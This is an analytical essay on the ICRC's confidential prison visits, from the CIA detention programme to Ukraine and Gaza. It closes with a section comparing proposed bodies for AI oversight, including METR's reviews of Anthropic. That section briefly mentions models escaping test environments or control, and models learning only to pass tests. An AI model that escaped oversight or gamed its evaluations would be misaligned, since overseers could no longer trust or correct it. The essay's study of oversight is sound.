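In September 2006 President George W. Bush acknowledged the CIA's secret detention programme and moved fourteen of its prisoners to Guantánamo. ICRC delegates interviewed each of them in private that October and December. Their accounts matched closely, although the CIA had kept the men apart and they had had little chance to agree on a story. Three described suffocation by water, and ten said their captors had forced them to stand in painful positions for long periods. The ICRC concluded that the CIA had tortured many of them. On 14 February 2007 it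 sent its report to John Rizzo, the agency's acting general counsel.

The private report did not end harsh interrogation. The Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the programme, released in 2014, found that the CIA deprived another prisoner, Muhammad Rahim, of sleep for days at a time in the second half of 2007.

President Barack Obama closed the CIA's prisons on 22 January 2009, two days after taking office. He also ordered agencies to tell the ICRC about anyone they held in an armed conflict and to give it timely access. The journalist Mark Danner published extracts from the ICRC's report in *The New York Review of Books* that March, and the full text followed in April, so the leak cannot have caused the closure. Press reports that exposed the secret prisons in 2005 may have contributed, as may the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2006 that prisoners from the conflict with al-Qaeda had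 basic protections under the Geneva Conventions. Bush emptied the prisons, for a time, a little over two months after that ruling.

### The 2013 order

The ICRC's legal privilege faced a harder test at Guantánamo, where lawyers for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and four other men accused of the 2001 attacks wanted the ICRC's correspondence with the government about detention conditions, partly to argue against death sentences. The ICRC claimed an absolute privilege. In November 2013 the military judge, Colonel James Pohl, ordered prosecutors to give him the correspondence so he could decide what the defence should see.

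This was close to the approach Hunt had recommended, and the defendants faced execution. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court, so Rule 73 did not apply. The order also covered papers in the government's own files, and no delegate had to testify. It is unclear how much of the correspondence, if any, reached the defence.

The visits continued after the order. In March 2023 Patrick Hamilton, the head of the ICRC's delegation for the United States and Canada, returned to Guantánamo, where he had first seen prisoners twenty years earlier. According to JURIST's *Red Cross delegate* (2023), he found that the remaining prisoners were showing symptoms of accelerated ageing.

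### Secrecy or exposure

Private warnings worked best in Iraq in the first half of 2003, when officers there could stop a practice themselves. They achieved much less at Abu Ghraib, at Guantánamo and in the CIA's prisons, where interrogators were following a system that their superiors had approved or would defend. The larger changes there came after photographs, press investigations, court rulings or a new president.

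The leaks of ICRC reports had less effect than the attention they received might suggest. The criminal investigation at Abu Ghraib and the closure of the CIA's prisons both came before the reports on them leaked. The clearest result of a leak was the new route for reports in Iraq, but even there the leaked report's effect is hard to separate from that of the photographs.

The ICRC had predicted that it would lose access as a result of disclosure, but the United States kept admitting delegates after two major leaks, a public complaint and a judge's order. This is evidence against a strong version of that prediction, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the ICRC published its own reports, because a government has less reason to punish the ICRC for a leak the ICRC did not want.

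Three cases cannot support a general rule, especially when they all involve one government, and some of the same officials, during the same few years. That government faced independent courts, an elected legislature and a free press, which could turn an exposed abuse into a lawsuit or a hearing. A government without these checks might expel the delegates. The sample is also biased towards failure, because leaks tend to involve scandals. If a prison governor stopped beatings after a delegate's visit, the report probably remains confidential.

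## 2022–2026: refused access in Ukraine and Gaza, and shrinking funds

The ICRC has long argued that it would lose access to prisoners if it publicized its findings. In Ukraine and Gaza it has kept them largely confidential, but the captors have still refused it most or all access. Russia has let delegates see few of its Ukrainian prisoners. Hamas let them see none of its hostages, and Israel has allowed no visits to Palestinian detainees since October 2023. Russia and Israel have a treaty duty to admit delegates. The ICRC has done better at passing on names, which it can do without entering a camp.

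### A tracing bureau for one war

On 18 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Central Tracing Agency opened a bureau in Geneva that works only on this war. In a briefing paper, the ICRC (2026) describes a team of about 60 people of 26 nationalities, including specialists in data and forensic science. The bureau has stayed in Geneva for more than four years, whereas the Agency moved the work of similar teams for the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 Iraq war out of the city within four months.

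As the Geneva Conventions require, Russia and Ukraine each run a national information bureau, which is supposed to report captured enemy soldiers to the ICRC in Geneva. ICRC staff pass the details to the other side's bureau and check whether the soldier's family has asked about him. If so, the ICRC or a National Society tells the family.

The Geneva staff also use capture cards, websites, social media and the names that delegates collect during visits. They link people who disappeared at the same place and time or served in the same unit, because news of one may lead to the others. The clerks of 1914 did this on paper, with an index of missing soldiers by regiment and company.

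The number of people whom families are looking for has risen rapidly. In early 2024, the Kyiv Post reported that the ICRC was trying to trace 23,000 people. The ICRC counted 205,000 in its statistics for January 2026 (ICRC, 2026) and 266,000 in those for July (ICRC, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *МККК получил более 300 000 запросов о поиске пропавших в украинском конфликте* (2026) that the ICRC had received more than 300,000 search requests by the end of October.

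| Date | People sought | Families given news | Personal messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 23,000 | – | – |
| End of January 2026 | 205,000 | 16,300 | 27,500 |
| End of July 2026 | 266,000 | 18,000 | 34,300 |
| End of October 2026 | Over 300,000 (requests) | – | – |

The October figure may overstate the growth since July, because it counts requests rather than people and two relatives may ask about the same soldier. But the ICRC's own totals show the same trend, with the list growing by about 10,000 people a month between January and July while fewer than 300 families a month got an answer. Even the full list omits many missing people, because their families never contact the ICRC.

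The bureau probably can't do much about most of this gap. Many of the people on its list must have died on the battlefield, so they won't appear on any list of prisoners. Families hear of a death only once the authorities have identified the body, which can take years if it lies between the front lines.

The system works better for prisoners. By the end of July the two governments had sent Geneva information on almost 23,200 people, most of them prisoners of war and some since released. A notification informs the family and also gives the prisoner some protection, because a captor who has admitted holding him will find it harder to make him disappear.

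The bureau had also passed more than 41,200 letters between the two governments' bureaux. It cannot confirm that prisoners received them, because delivery is up to the captor. The ICRC's *Ukraine* (2026), a notice to the families of confirmed prisoners, encourages them to write and explains that their letters go to the detaining authorities. The ICRC and National Societies delivered the 34,300 personal messages themselves, so those are more certain to have arrived. Some are only a few spoken words saying that a man is alive and well.

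Families can seek news of missing soldiers without going through the ICRC. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s missing army* reports that Russian families have sent more than 144,000 appeals to Ukraine's Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War, a government body. Ukraine probably invites these appeals partly because it can learn about Russian losses from them. But judging by the number of appeals, it also seems that many Russians could not get an answer from their own government.

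### Visits on one side of the front

Pierre Krähenbühl, who defended the ICRC's discretion over Abu Ghraib in 2004, is now its director general. In a February 2026 interview, published by RFE/RL as *Red Cross Chief Says Russia Blocking Access to Ukrainian Prisoners Of War*, he said that delegates had visited 8,400 prisoners of war since 2022, the large majority of them in Ukraine. He thanked the Ukrainian authorities for their cooperation but said the ICRC did not have "the level of access we would wish" in Russia.

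In May the head of the ICRC's Moscow delegation, Rania Mashlab, said it had visited 8,000 prisoners of war since 2022, according to Bernama's *ICRC Visits 8,000 Prisoners Of War In Russia, Ukraine Since 2022* (2026). This is lower than the earlier figure, presumably because she was rounding. She said that most of the prisoners were Russians and that more specific information was strictly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many Ukrainians the delegates have seen.

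Ukraine's Coordination Headquarters says ICRC delegates have had no access to Ukrainian prisoners of war in Russia since 2024 (Stanovych, 2026, *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024*). About 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners now face prosecution there. One soldier's wife said that whenever families find out where a man is, Russia moves him to another prison and they lose contact again. The ICRC says it has less access than it would wish but will not give figures, so its account is compatible with the Ukrainian one.

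UN human rights monitors have found that most of the released Ukrainians they interviewed had suffered torture or other ill-treatment. The monitors have also documented abuse of Russian prisoners by Ukrainian forces, mostly soon after capture. Russia denies mistreating prisoners and says it follows the Third Convention, but the Convention allows visits to be restricted only temporarily, and Russia's restrictions are in their fifth year.

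Ukraine has often been angry with the ICRC. In March 2022, many Ukrainians objected when its president, Peter Maurer, met the Russian foreign minister in Moscow, and a rumour spread that the organisation was helping to deport Ukrainians to Russia. The ICRC denied this and said it had to talk to both sides. That October, the Ukrainian president's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, gave the ICRC three days to reach the prison at Olenivka, in the occupied Donetsk region, where an explosion in July had killed dozens of Ukrainian prisoners.

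The ICRC answered on 14 October. According to The Kyiv Independent, it said it had been ready to go to Olenivka, that it still had no access to thousands of prisoners, and that this breached the Geneva Convention. It added that it "cannot access by force a place of detention". It announced some visits to Ukrainian prisoners that December, but they did not lead to regular access.

When asked what leverage the ICRC had, Krähenbühl told RFE/RL that it could work only through dialogue. He would not say how many requests Russia had refused or publicly discuss reports of torture. He said long experience had shown that quiet diplomacy worked best.

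The ICRC has at least pursued that diplomacy at the highest level, which it failed to do with Nazi Germany. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, arrived in Moscow on 30 June for two days of talks (ICRC, *Russia*, 2026). Nearly four months later, Ukraine was still reporting no access. She may have won less visible concessions, such as faster notification of names, but there is no public sign that her visit gained the ICRC access to any camps.

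The case for publicly condemning Russia looks fairly strong under the ICRC's 2005 guidelines. The reported violations are serious and repeated, the UN has documented them, and private requests have failed for years. It is less clear that a condemnation would help the prisoners. Russia could retaliate by withholding prisoners' names and letters, which would hurt families more than losing visits that hardly take place. That risk is a better reason for caution than the claim that quiet diplomacy works best, since quiet diplomacy has done very little to secure prison visits in Russia.

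### Prisoner exchanges without the ICRC

Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners dozens of times, either by direct agreement or with the help of other governments, most often the United Arab Emirates. The ICRC does not negotiate these exchanges, although people often assume it does. In September 2022, Turkey and Saudi Arabia helped arrange the release of more than 200 Ukrainians, including commanders who had defended Mariupol. Direct talks in Istanbul in 2025 led to several of the largest exchanges of the war. Qatar has mediated the return of Ukrainian children from Russia, and the ICRC has helped about 100 children get home.

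Reciprocity did not open the Russian camps to inspectors, although it seemed likely to. Germany and the western Allies admitted inspectors during the Second World War partly because each wanted its own men back in good health. In February 2026, by Ukraine's count, Russia held about 7,000 Ukrainian soldiers and Ukraine held nearly 4,000 Russians.

One reason Russia has not given the ICRC similar access may be that Ukraine admits delegates whatever Russia does. Russia gets visits and news for its soldiers without giving Ukraine anything in return. Ukraine could bar delegates from its own camps in protest, but that would break the Convention, hurt its reputation with the Western governments that arm it, and punish Russian prisoners for decisions made in Moscow. The Convention binds Ukraine even when Russia violates it, which removes the threat on which reciprocity depends.

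Exchanges also give both governments something they want more than visits. A government that can get a soldier home has less reason to bargain over the conditions in his camp, and the captor can choose whom to release and when. Russia may find the Ukrainians it holds more useful if their families are desperate, because those families will press the Ukrainian government to agree to an exchange. Germany used French prisoners' letters home in the same way in 1916.

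Russia also has something to lose from private interviews if the accounts of torture are accurate. Iran was in a similar position in the 1980s, when it stopped visits that threatened its attempts to re-educate Iraqi prisoners. The Russian government may also care less about its captured men than Ukraine does about its own. The 144,000 appeals to Ukraine fit this explanation but don't prove it, since any family would try every channel.

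Reciprocity still seems to operate in this war, but it covers fewer things. The two governments exchange prisoners, names, letters and the bodies of the dead, but not inspections, because only Ukraine seems to value inspections enough to give something in return for them.

### Hostages in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages to Gaza. No ICRC delegate visited the hostages there. The ICRC asked for access from the start and called publicly for their release, but it did not know where they were and could not reach them unless the groups holding them agreed.

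A visit would have exposed Hamas to a danger that an ordinary prison service does not face. The hostages were valuable only as long as Israel could not find them, and a delegate travelling to see them could have led the Israeli army there. Hamas also had little to gain from showing that it treated them properly, since taking them was already a crime. A promise of confidentiality could not have removed the danger or given Hamas more to gain.

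The ICRC did bring hostages out of Gaza in November 2023, early 2025 and October 2025, after Egypt, Qatar and the United States had brokered deals. It collected the hostages from Hamas, drove them to Israeli forces, and helped with the return of Palestinian prisoners. In the October 2025 release, Hamas freed the last 20 living hostages. At some handovers in 2025, Hamas paraded hostages on a stage in front of a crowd while ICRC staff stood by. The ICRC asked for more dignified and private handovers but kept taking part, because refusing could have delayed a release.

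Many Israelis saw this as a taxi service and accused the ICRC of abandoning the hostages. Eli Cohen, then Israel's foreign minister, said in 2023 that the ICRC had no right to exist if it could not visit them. The ICRC replied that it could not force its way in and that public pressure on Hamas might make things worse. Middle East Monitor's *Red Ribbons Campaign presses Red Cross to resume visits to Palestinians* (2026) reports that Palestinian campaigners have also pressed the ICRC, over visits to Israeli jails, although it was Israel that had stopped them.

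These complaints do not show that the ICRC favoured either side, since it could not visit the captives in either case. But its own discretion made the suspicion harder to answer, because families who knew that nobody had visited their relatives could not see what delegates had requested in private or judge how hard they had pushed.

### Israel's ban and its Supreme Court

Before the war, Israel had let ICRC delegates visit Palestinian prisoners for decades. The visits began after the Six-Day War of 1967, and the Israel Prison Service wrote rules for them in 2002, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*. Reciprocity cannot explain this record, because Israel went on admitting delegates to its prisons from 2006 to 2011, while Hamas held the Israeli soldier Gilad Shalit in Gaza and never let the ICRC see him.

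After 7 October, Israel stopped the visits and stopped giving the ICRC information about detainees. One of its reasons was that Hamas was denying visits to the hostages. It also told the court that terrorist organisations might exploit information passed through apparently innocent channels. Gulf Times' *Israel top court strikes down ban on ICRC prison visits* (2026) notes that the ban limited independent checks on Israeli prisons when Palestinians there were reportedly facing abuse, starvation and a lack of medical care.

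Four Israeli human rights organisations petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2024. The government repeatedly asked for extensions. In the meantime, the International Court of Justice said in an October 2025 advisory opinion that Israel must respect the right of detained Palestinians from the occupied territories to be visited by the ICRC. Such opinions are not binding, and Israel did not change its policy.

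On 3 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the ban was unlawful. Justice Daphne Barak-Erez held that neither Israeli nor international law allowed an open-ended ban on visits to a whole category of detainees. The government could restrict visits in specific circumstances but had to justify each restriction. Justice Noam Sohlberg thought Israeli law was enough to decide the case, because the government had neither changed its own rules nor explained why it could ignore them. The ICRC said it was ready to resume visits.

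Swan (2026), in *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel’s Supreme Court demands*, points out that the ban remained in place after all the hostages had been returned. Israel may have been sincere when it appealed to reciprocity in 2023, but reciprocity cannot explain why the policy continued.

The ruling did not get ICRC delegates into the prisons. In August, the prison service drew up a procedure that would restrict the visits, according to Israel National News' *Haaretz against Ben Gvir* (2026). In early September, the Palestinian newspaper Al-Manar, in *إعلام عبري* (2026), cited an Israeli television report that delegates would return within days. According to the same report, the government had tried to delay the visits until after the election of 27 October. The party of the national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, had also proposed a law to keep the ICRC out of the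 prisons, but it had not passed because ultra-Orthodox members of parliament withheld their votes. On 7 September, Israel National News' *Red Cross visits to terrorists to resume* (2026) reported that Ben Gvir had criticised the court's directive.

Two days later, ICRC staff toured a prison and held a technical meeting with the prison service, but did not meet or talk to any detainees, according to a statement that the Palestinian broadcaster Ajyal published in *الصليب الأحمر يستعد لاستئناف زيارة المعتقلين في سجون الاحتلال*. The ICRC presented the tour as preparation for real visits. It openly said that its staff had not met any detainees, so the tour gave Israel much less cover than the Theresienstadt visit had given Germany.

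On 27 September the judges found that the government was still not obeying their June ruling. They did not penalise the government for contempt of court, IsraelInfo's *БАГАЦ не наказал Управление тюрем за неисполнение решения суда* reported, but gave it until 11 October to explain how it would resume the visits.

The first concrete result was a list of the Palestinians Israel held, including those from Gaza. On 25 October the ICRC confirmed that it had received the names from Israel and had begun to tell the families. The Yeshiva World's *RED CROSS DEVELOPMENT* called this the first such comprehensive disclosure since the Hamas attack. The visits had still not resumed on 3 November, according to Libnanews' *Détenus palestiniens* (2026).

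The ICRC meanwhile continued to help detainees after their release. In July 2026 it took 60 of them to Nasser Medical Complex in Gaza, according to WAFA's *ICRC facilitates transfer of 60 released detainees to Nasser Medical Complex* (2026). WAFA's *ICRC facilitates transfer of nine Gaza released detainees to hospital* (2026) reported that the ICRC moved nine more to hospital that month, then again called publicly for access to all detainees.

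### Names before visits

Russia and Israel have faced few consequences for refusing visits. Both already face criticism and sanctions or lawsuits over much larger matters, such as the invasion of Ukraine and the destruction of Gaza, and breaking the rules on prison visits adds little to that pressure. Other states, despite their promise to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, have not made visits a condition of anything that either government badly wants.

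The strongest pressure on Israel came from its own judges, who could set deadlines and order the government to justify itself. Even so, a ruling took 28 months, and a list of names took nearly five more. No Russian court is likely to do as much, so Ukrainian prisoners depend almost entirely on the Russian government's decisions.

In both countries, the ICRC has found it easier to obtain captives' names than to visit them. From a list, the enemy and the families learn who is in captivity, but not how the guards treat them. A government that is hiding abuse therefore risks much less by providing a list than by allowing private interviews. Providing a list also relieves pressure from families and helps both sides prepare exchanges. Tracing can therefore continue without visits, as it has between Russia and Ukraine.

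But tracing also depends on the captor's consent. Israel withheld comprehensive lists for three years, and Russia has not confirmed everyone it holds. The people a captor leaves off its lists are probably in the most danger, and the Geneva bureau can do the least for them.

### Job cuts and a few large donors

The ICRC has shrunk during these wars. Its budget had more than doubled in the decade before 2023, but then several large donors cut their aid while inflation raised its costs. In the spring of 2023 it was about 430 million Swiss francs short and announced some 1,500 job cuts. By that September it expected to lose about 4,000 of its 22,700 jobs. In November 2025 it announced that it would cut about 2,900 more jobs and reduce its budget for 2026 by 17 per cent, to 1.8 billion francs.

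Governments and the European Commission provide well over four-fifths of the ICRC's money. The United States has long been the largest donor, usually paying around a quarter of the total. Other main donors include Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the European Commission. Russia and China give very little. The ICRC therefore gets most of its income from the United States, its allies and Switzerland, although it has to be acceptable to all sides.

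There is little sign that these donors dictate what the ICRC says about the two wars. Most of them support Ukraine, but the ICRC has refused to denounce Russia's treatment of prisoners, although Ukraine wants it to. The United States is Israel's closest ally, but the ICRC has still called publicly for access to Palestinian detainees. If Western funding explained why Russia refused access, Israel should have been more willing to grant it, since its allies provide most of the money.

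Donors can influence the ICRC in less obvious ways. They can pay for work in a war their voters care about and leave another short of money. This makes it harder for the ICRC to be impartial, even if no one asks it to take sides. A government that dislikes a delegate's findings can also try to discredit them by pointing to who funds the ICRC. Because a few donors provide so much of the money, a change of government in one donor country can force the ICRC to close offices in unrelated countries. The cuts since 2023 show that this last danger is real, but there is little evidence that donors have bought the ICRC's silence or its criticism.

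## 2023–2026: proposals for neutral oversight of AI

ICRC delegates look at food, beds, medical care and punishments, and a captor usually gives away little by showing them. An AI safety body would have to look at things that companies and states guard as secrets. An AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, and learning its methods could save a rival months of work. Computing clusters, the halls of specialised chips where training takes place, reveal how much a company or country can build. The body would also want reports of incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. These can expose a developer to lawsuits and show attackers where its defences failed.

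Since 2023, people have proposed several kinds of neutral body to oversee AI, most of them modeled on existing institutions. One kind, the outside evaluator, is already operating.

| Type of body | Who lets it in | Who reads the findings | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, like the UN's climate panel | Nobody needs to, since it reads published research | Everyone | Nothing, since it does not look for violations |
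| Inspectorate, like the UN's nuclear agency | States that have joined a treaty | The agency's member states | Its board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| US–China agreement, drafted in 2025 | States that join the agreement | A technical body and a council that starts with the two powers | Sanctions, and disruption of the project if needed |
| Outside evaluator of a company | The company | The company, then the public after any redactions | Whatever the company decides |

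### Panels that read published research

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research that other scientists have published. Governments approve its main summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings. In October 2023, a group including Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called for a similar panel on AI safety. The next month, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers.

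In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but not an international AI agency. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its work covers only non-military AI. The assembly scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can carry out inspections or make binding rules.

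Rival states can join such panels because membership requires very little of them. But much of the best evidence about advanced AI is inside companies, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish test scores, but training may have taught their models only to do well on the tests. She worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. This is also a problem for inspectors, who need to know what counts as a violation.

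### Inspectorates backed by a treaty

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The new agency would inspect any project above a certain size and could restrict how developers used the results.

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. These states accept its inspectors as a condition of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its board, made up of member states, can report a violator to the Security Council, as it did in 1993 after North Korea refused a special inspection. North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

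A bigger problem for the comparison than North Korea is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's main inspection duty falls on states that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries furthest ahead in AI, which have the most to hide and the most power to refuse.

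The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to what AI would need, because it applies the same ban to all its members and sends inspectors into private chemical plants. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has about 100 inspectors. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects. In practice, states tend not to do so when the suspect has a great power behind it, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

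### Who inspects whom

Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study what sort of inspectorate an AI treaty should have. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It distinguishes between states that inspect each other, inspectors from a new organisation that the treaty creates, and inspectors borrowed from an existing organisation.

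In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an institution's inspectors did the work in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, institutions did the work in 47.4 per cent of cases. The paper explains that two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds cannot easily do so, and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

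The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how direct inspection works. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

States also watch each other from a distance, with satellites and other intelligence tools. The database has ten clauses that forbid interference with this monitoring and seven that forbid hiding things from it, all in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, meaning equipment left on site such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

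Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. They would model it on the OPCW, but it would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and data that developers volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others when something looked wrong or a member asked. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another.

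The figures count mechanisms, and one treaty can contain several, so the 99 mechanisms are not independent decisions. The figures also record what states agreed to, not whether it worked. Even in multilateral treaties, more than half of the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The authors assume that a treaty exists and leave aside whether the United States and China would sign one. If the first serious agreement is between those two countries alone, the data suggest they would inspect each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did much the same in 1962, when they dropped the plan to have the ICRC search ships bound for Cuba.

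Automatic triggers could get round a government's reluctance to accuse an ally, but not a refusal to admit inspectors. They might also produce many false alarms, because the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and its electricity use would probably not show which. The paper acknowledges this dual-use problem and adds two others. Inspection rules would need constant revision, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Companies could also easily hire inspectors away, because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer in advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

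### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft of an agreement between the United States and China is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

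The draft would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would face no controls. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have banned its training.

To enforce the limits, members would first have to find the chips, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They would then gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones as they were made. Monitors would begin by checking whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. The authors think this is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would also restrict research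 that leads towards superintelligence, which would be much harder to police and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

This design relies little on neutrality. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and each would keep its own means of checking the other. A technical body would coordinate the verification. Violators would face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects. These penalties might stop a small state, but if either power cheated, the other would have to confront it much as it would without an agreement.

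Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. They also warn that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of computation. A limit set in 2025 therefore becomes looser every year unless the council keeps lowering it.

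### Geneva as a name

There are few, if any, developed proposals for an AI body modelled on the ICRC. The idea got further in cybersecurity. In 2015 the researchers Tim Maurer and Duncan Hollis called for a "Red Cross for cyberspace". In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a Digital Geneva Convention to protect civilians from cyberattacks by governments. He wanted technology companies to be a neutral "Digital Switzerland" that helped customers everywhere and attacked no one.

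Smith also wanted an independent organisation, modelled on the IAEA, to investigate cyberattacks and publish evidence of which government was behind them. The ICRC would not do such work, because its rules keep most findings confidential and bar it from acting as a commission of inquiry. Governments never adopted his convention. The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit that opened in Geneva in 2019 with support from Microsoft and others, helps charities and other vulnerable organisations withstand attacks. Its work is closer to the Red Cross's relief work than to its prison visits.

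A body that rival AI powers let in because it kept their secrets would be different. Nobody seems to have worked out how it would choose its staff, what it would refuse to report or when it would speak publicly.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, probably comes closest to an independent inspector today. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. So one outside group can work with several commercial rivals at once. But all four companies are American, so the pilot does not show whether a Chinese developer would admit METR or an American one would admit a Chinese equivalent.

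Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to employees', and called on other developers to do the same. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported the arrangement in mid-October.

METR's review of 20 October predates those terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low as of July, mainly because the models were not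 capable enough. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and reported publicly that examples the company had left out of its public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had access to much more information for its next assessment, but less of the evidence was public. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

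METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to share its main conclusions freely, and to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let out this unwelcome finding, so the redactions were not simply a way to hide bad news.

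A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full assessment on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne 2026). He has a good point, because fear of helping competitors justifies keeping the material from the public but not obviously from a committee that promises to keep it secret. Anthropic may doubt that a committee of politicians could keep that promise, though its letter does not give that reason.

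SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. These are fair objections to calling METR a regulator, but weaker objections to relying on it for information, since it has published some findings that Anthropic would probably rather have avoided.

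Developers can also refuse government testing. In September 2026, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing.

### A discovery reported to one government

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The danger crossed borders, and the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

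The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, but they have told everyone the remedy, which is to switch to newer "post-quantum" encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. They are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 and say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

Starting with a government made sense because it could warn the operators of critical systems, and each additional recipient made a leak more likely. But people in every country rely on this kind of cryptography, and a foreign government cannot tell whether American intelligence agencies used the weaknesses before the public warning. A neutral body could have received the same report and alerted all states at once, if the companies had trusted it with one of the most valuable secrets in computing. No such body existed, and even if one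 had, American law and commercial interest would both have given the companies reasons to report to Washington.

### The US–China alert channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other directly of serious AI incidents and have set up a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Neither arrangement includes a neutral intermediary, as the two governments have described it.

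The current talks date from a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably infer this, and it gives both sides a reason to be careful about what they reveal.

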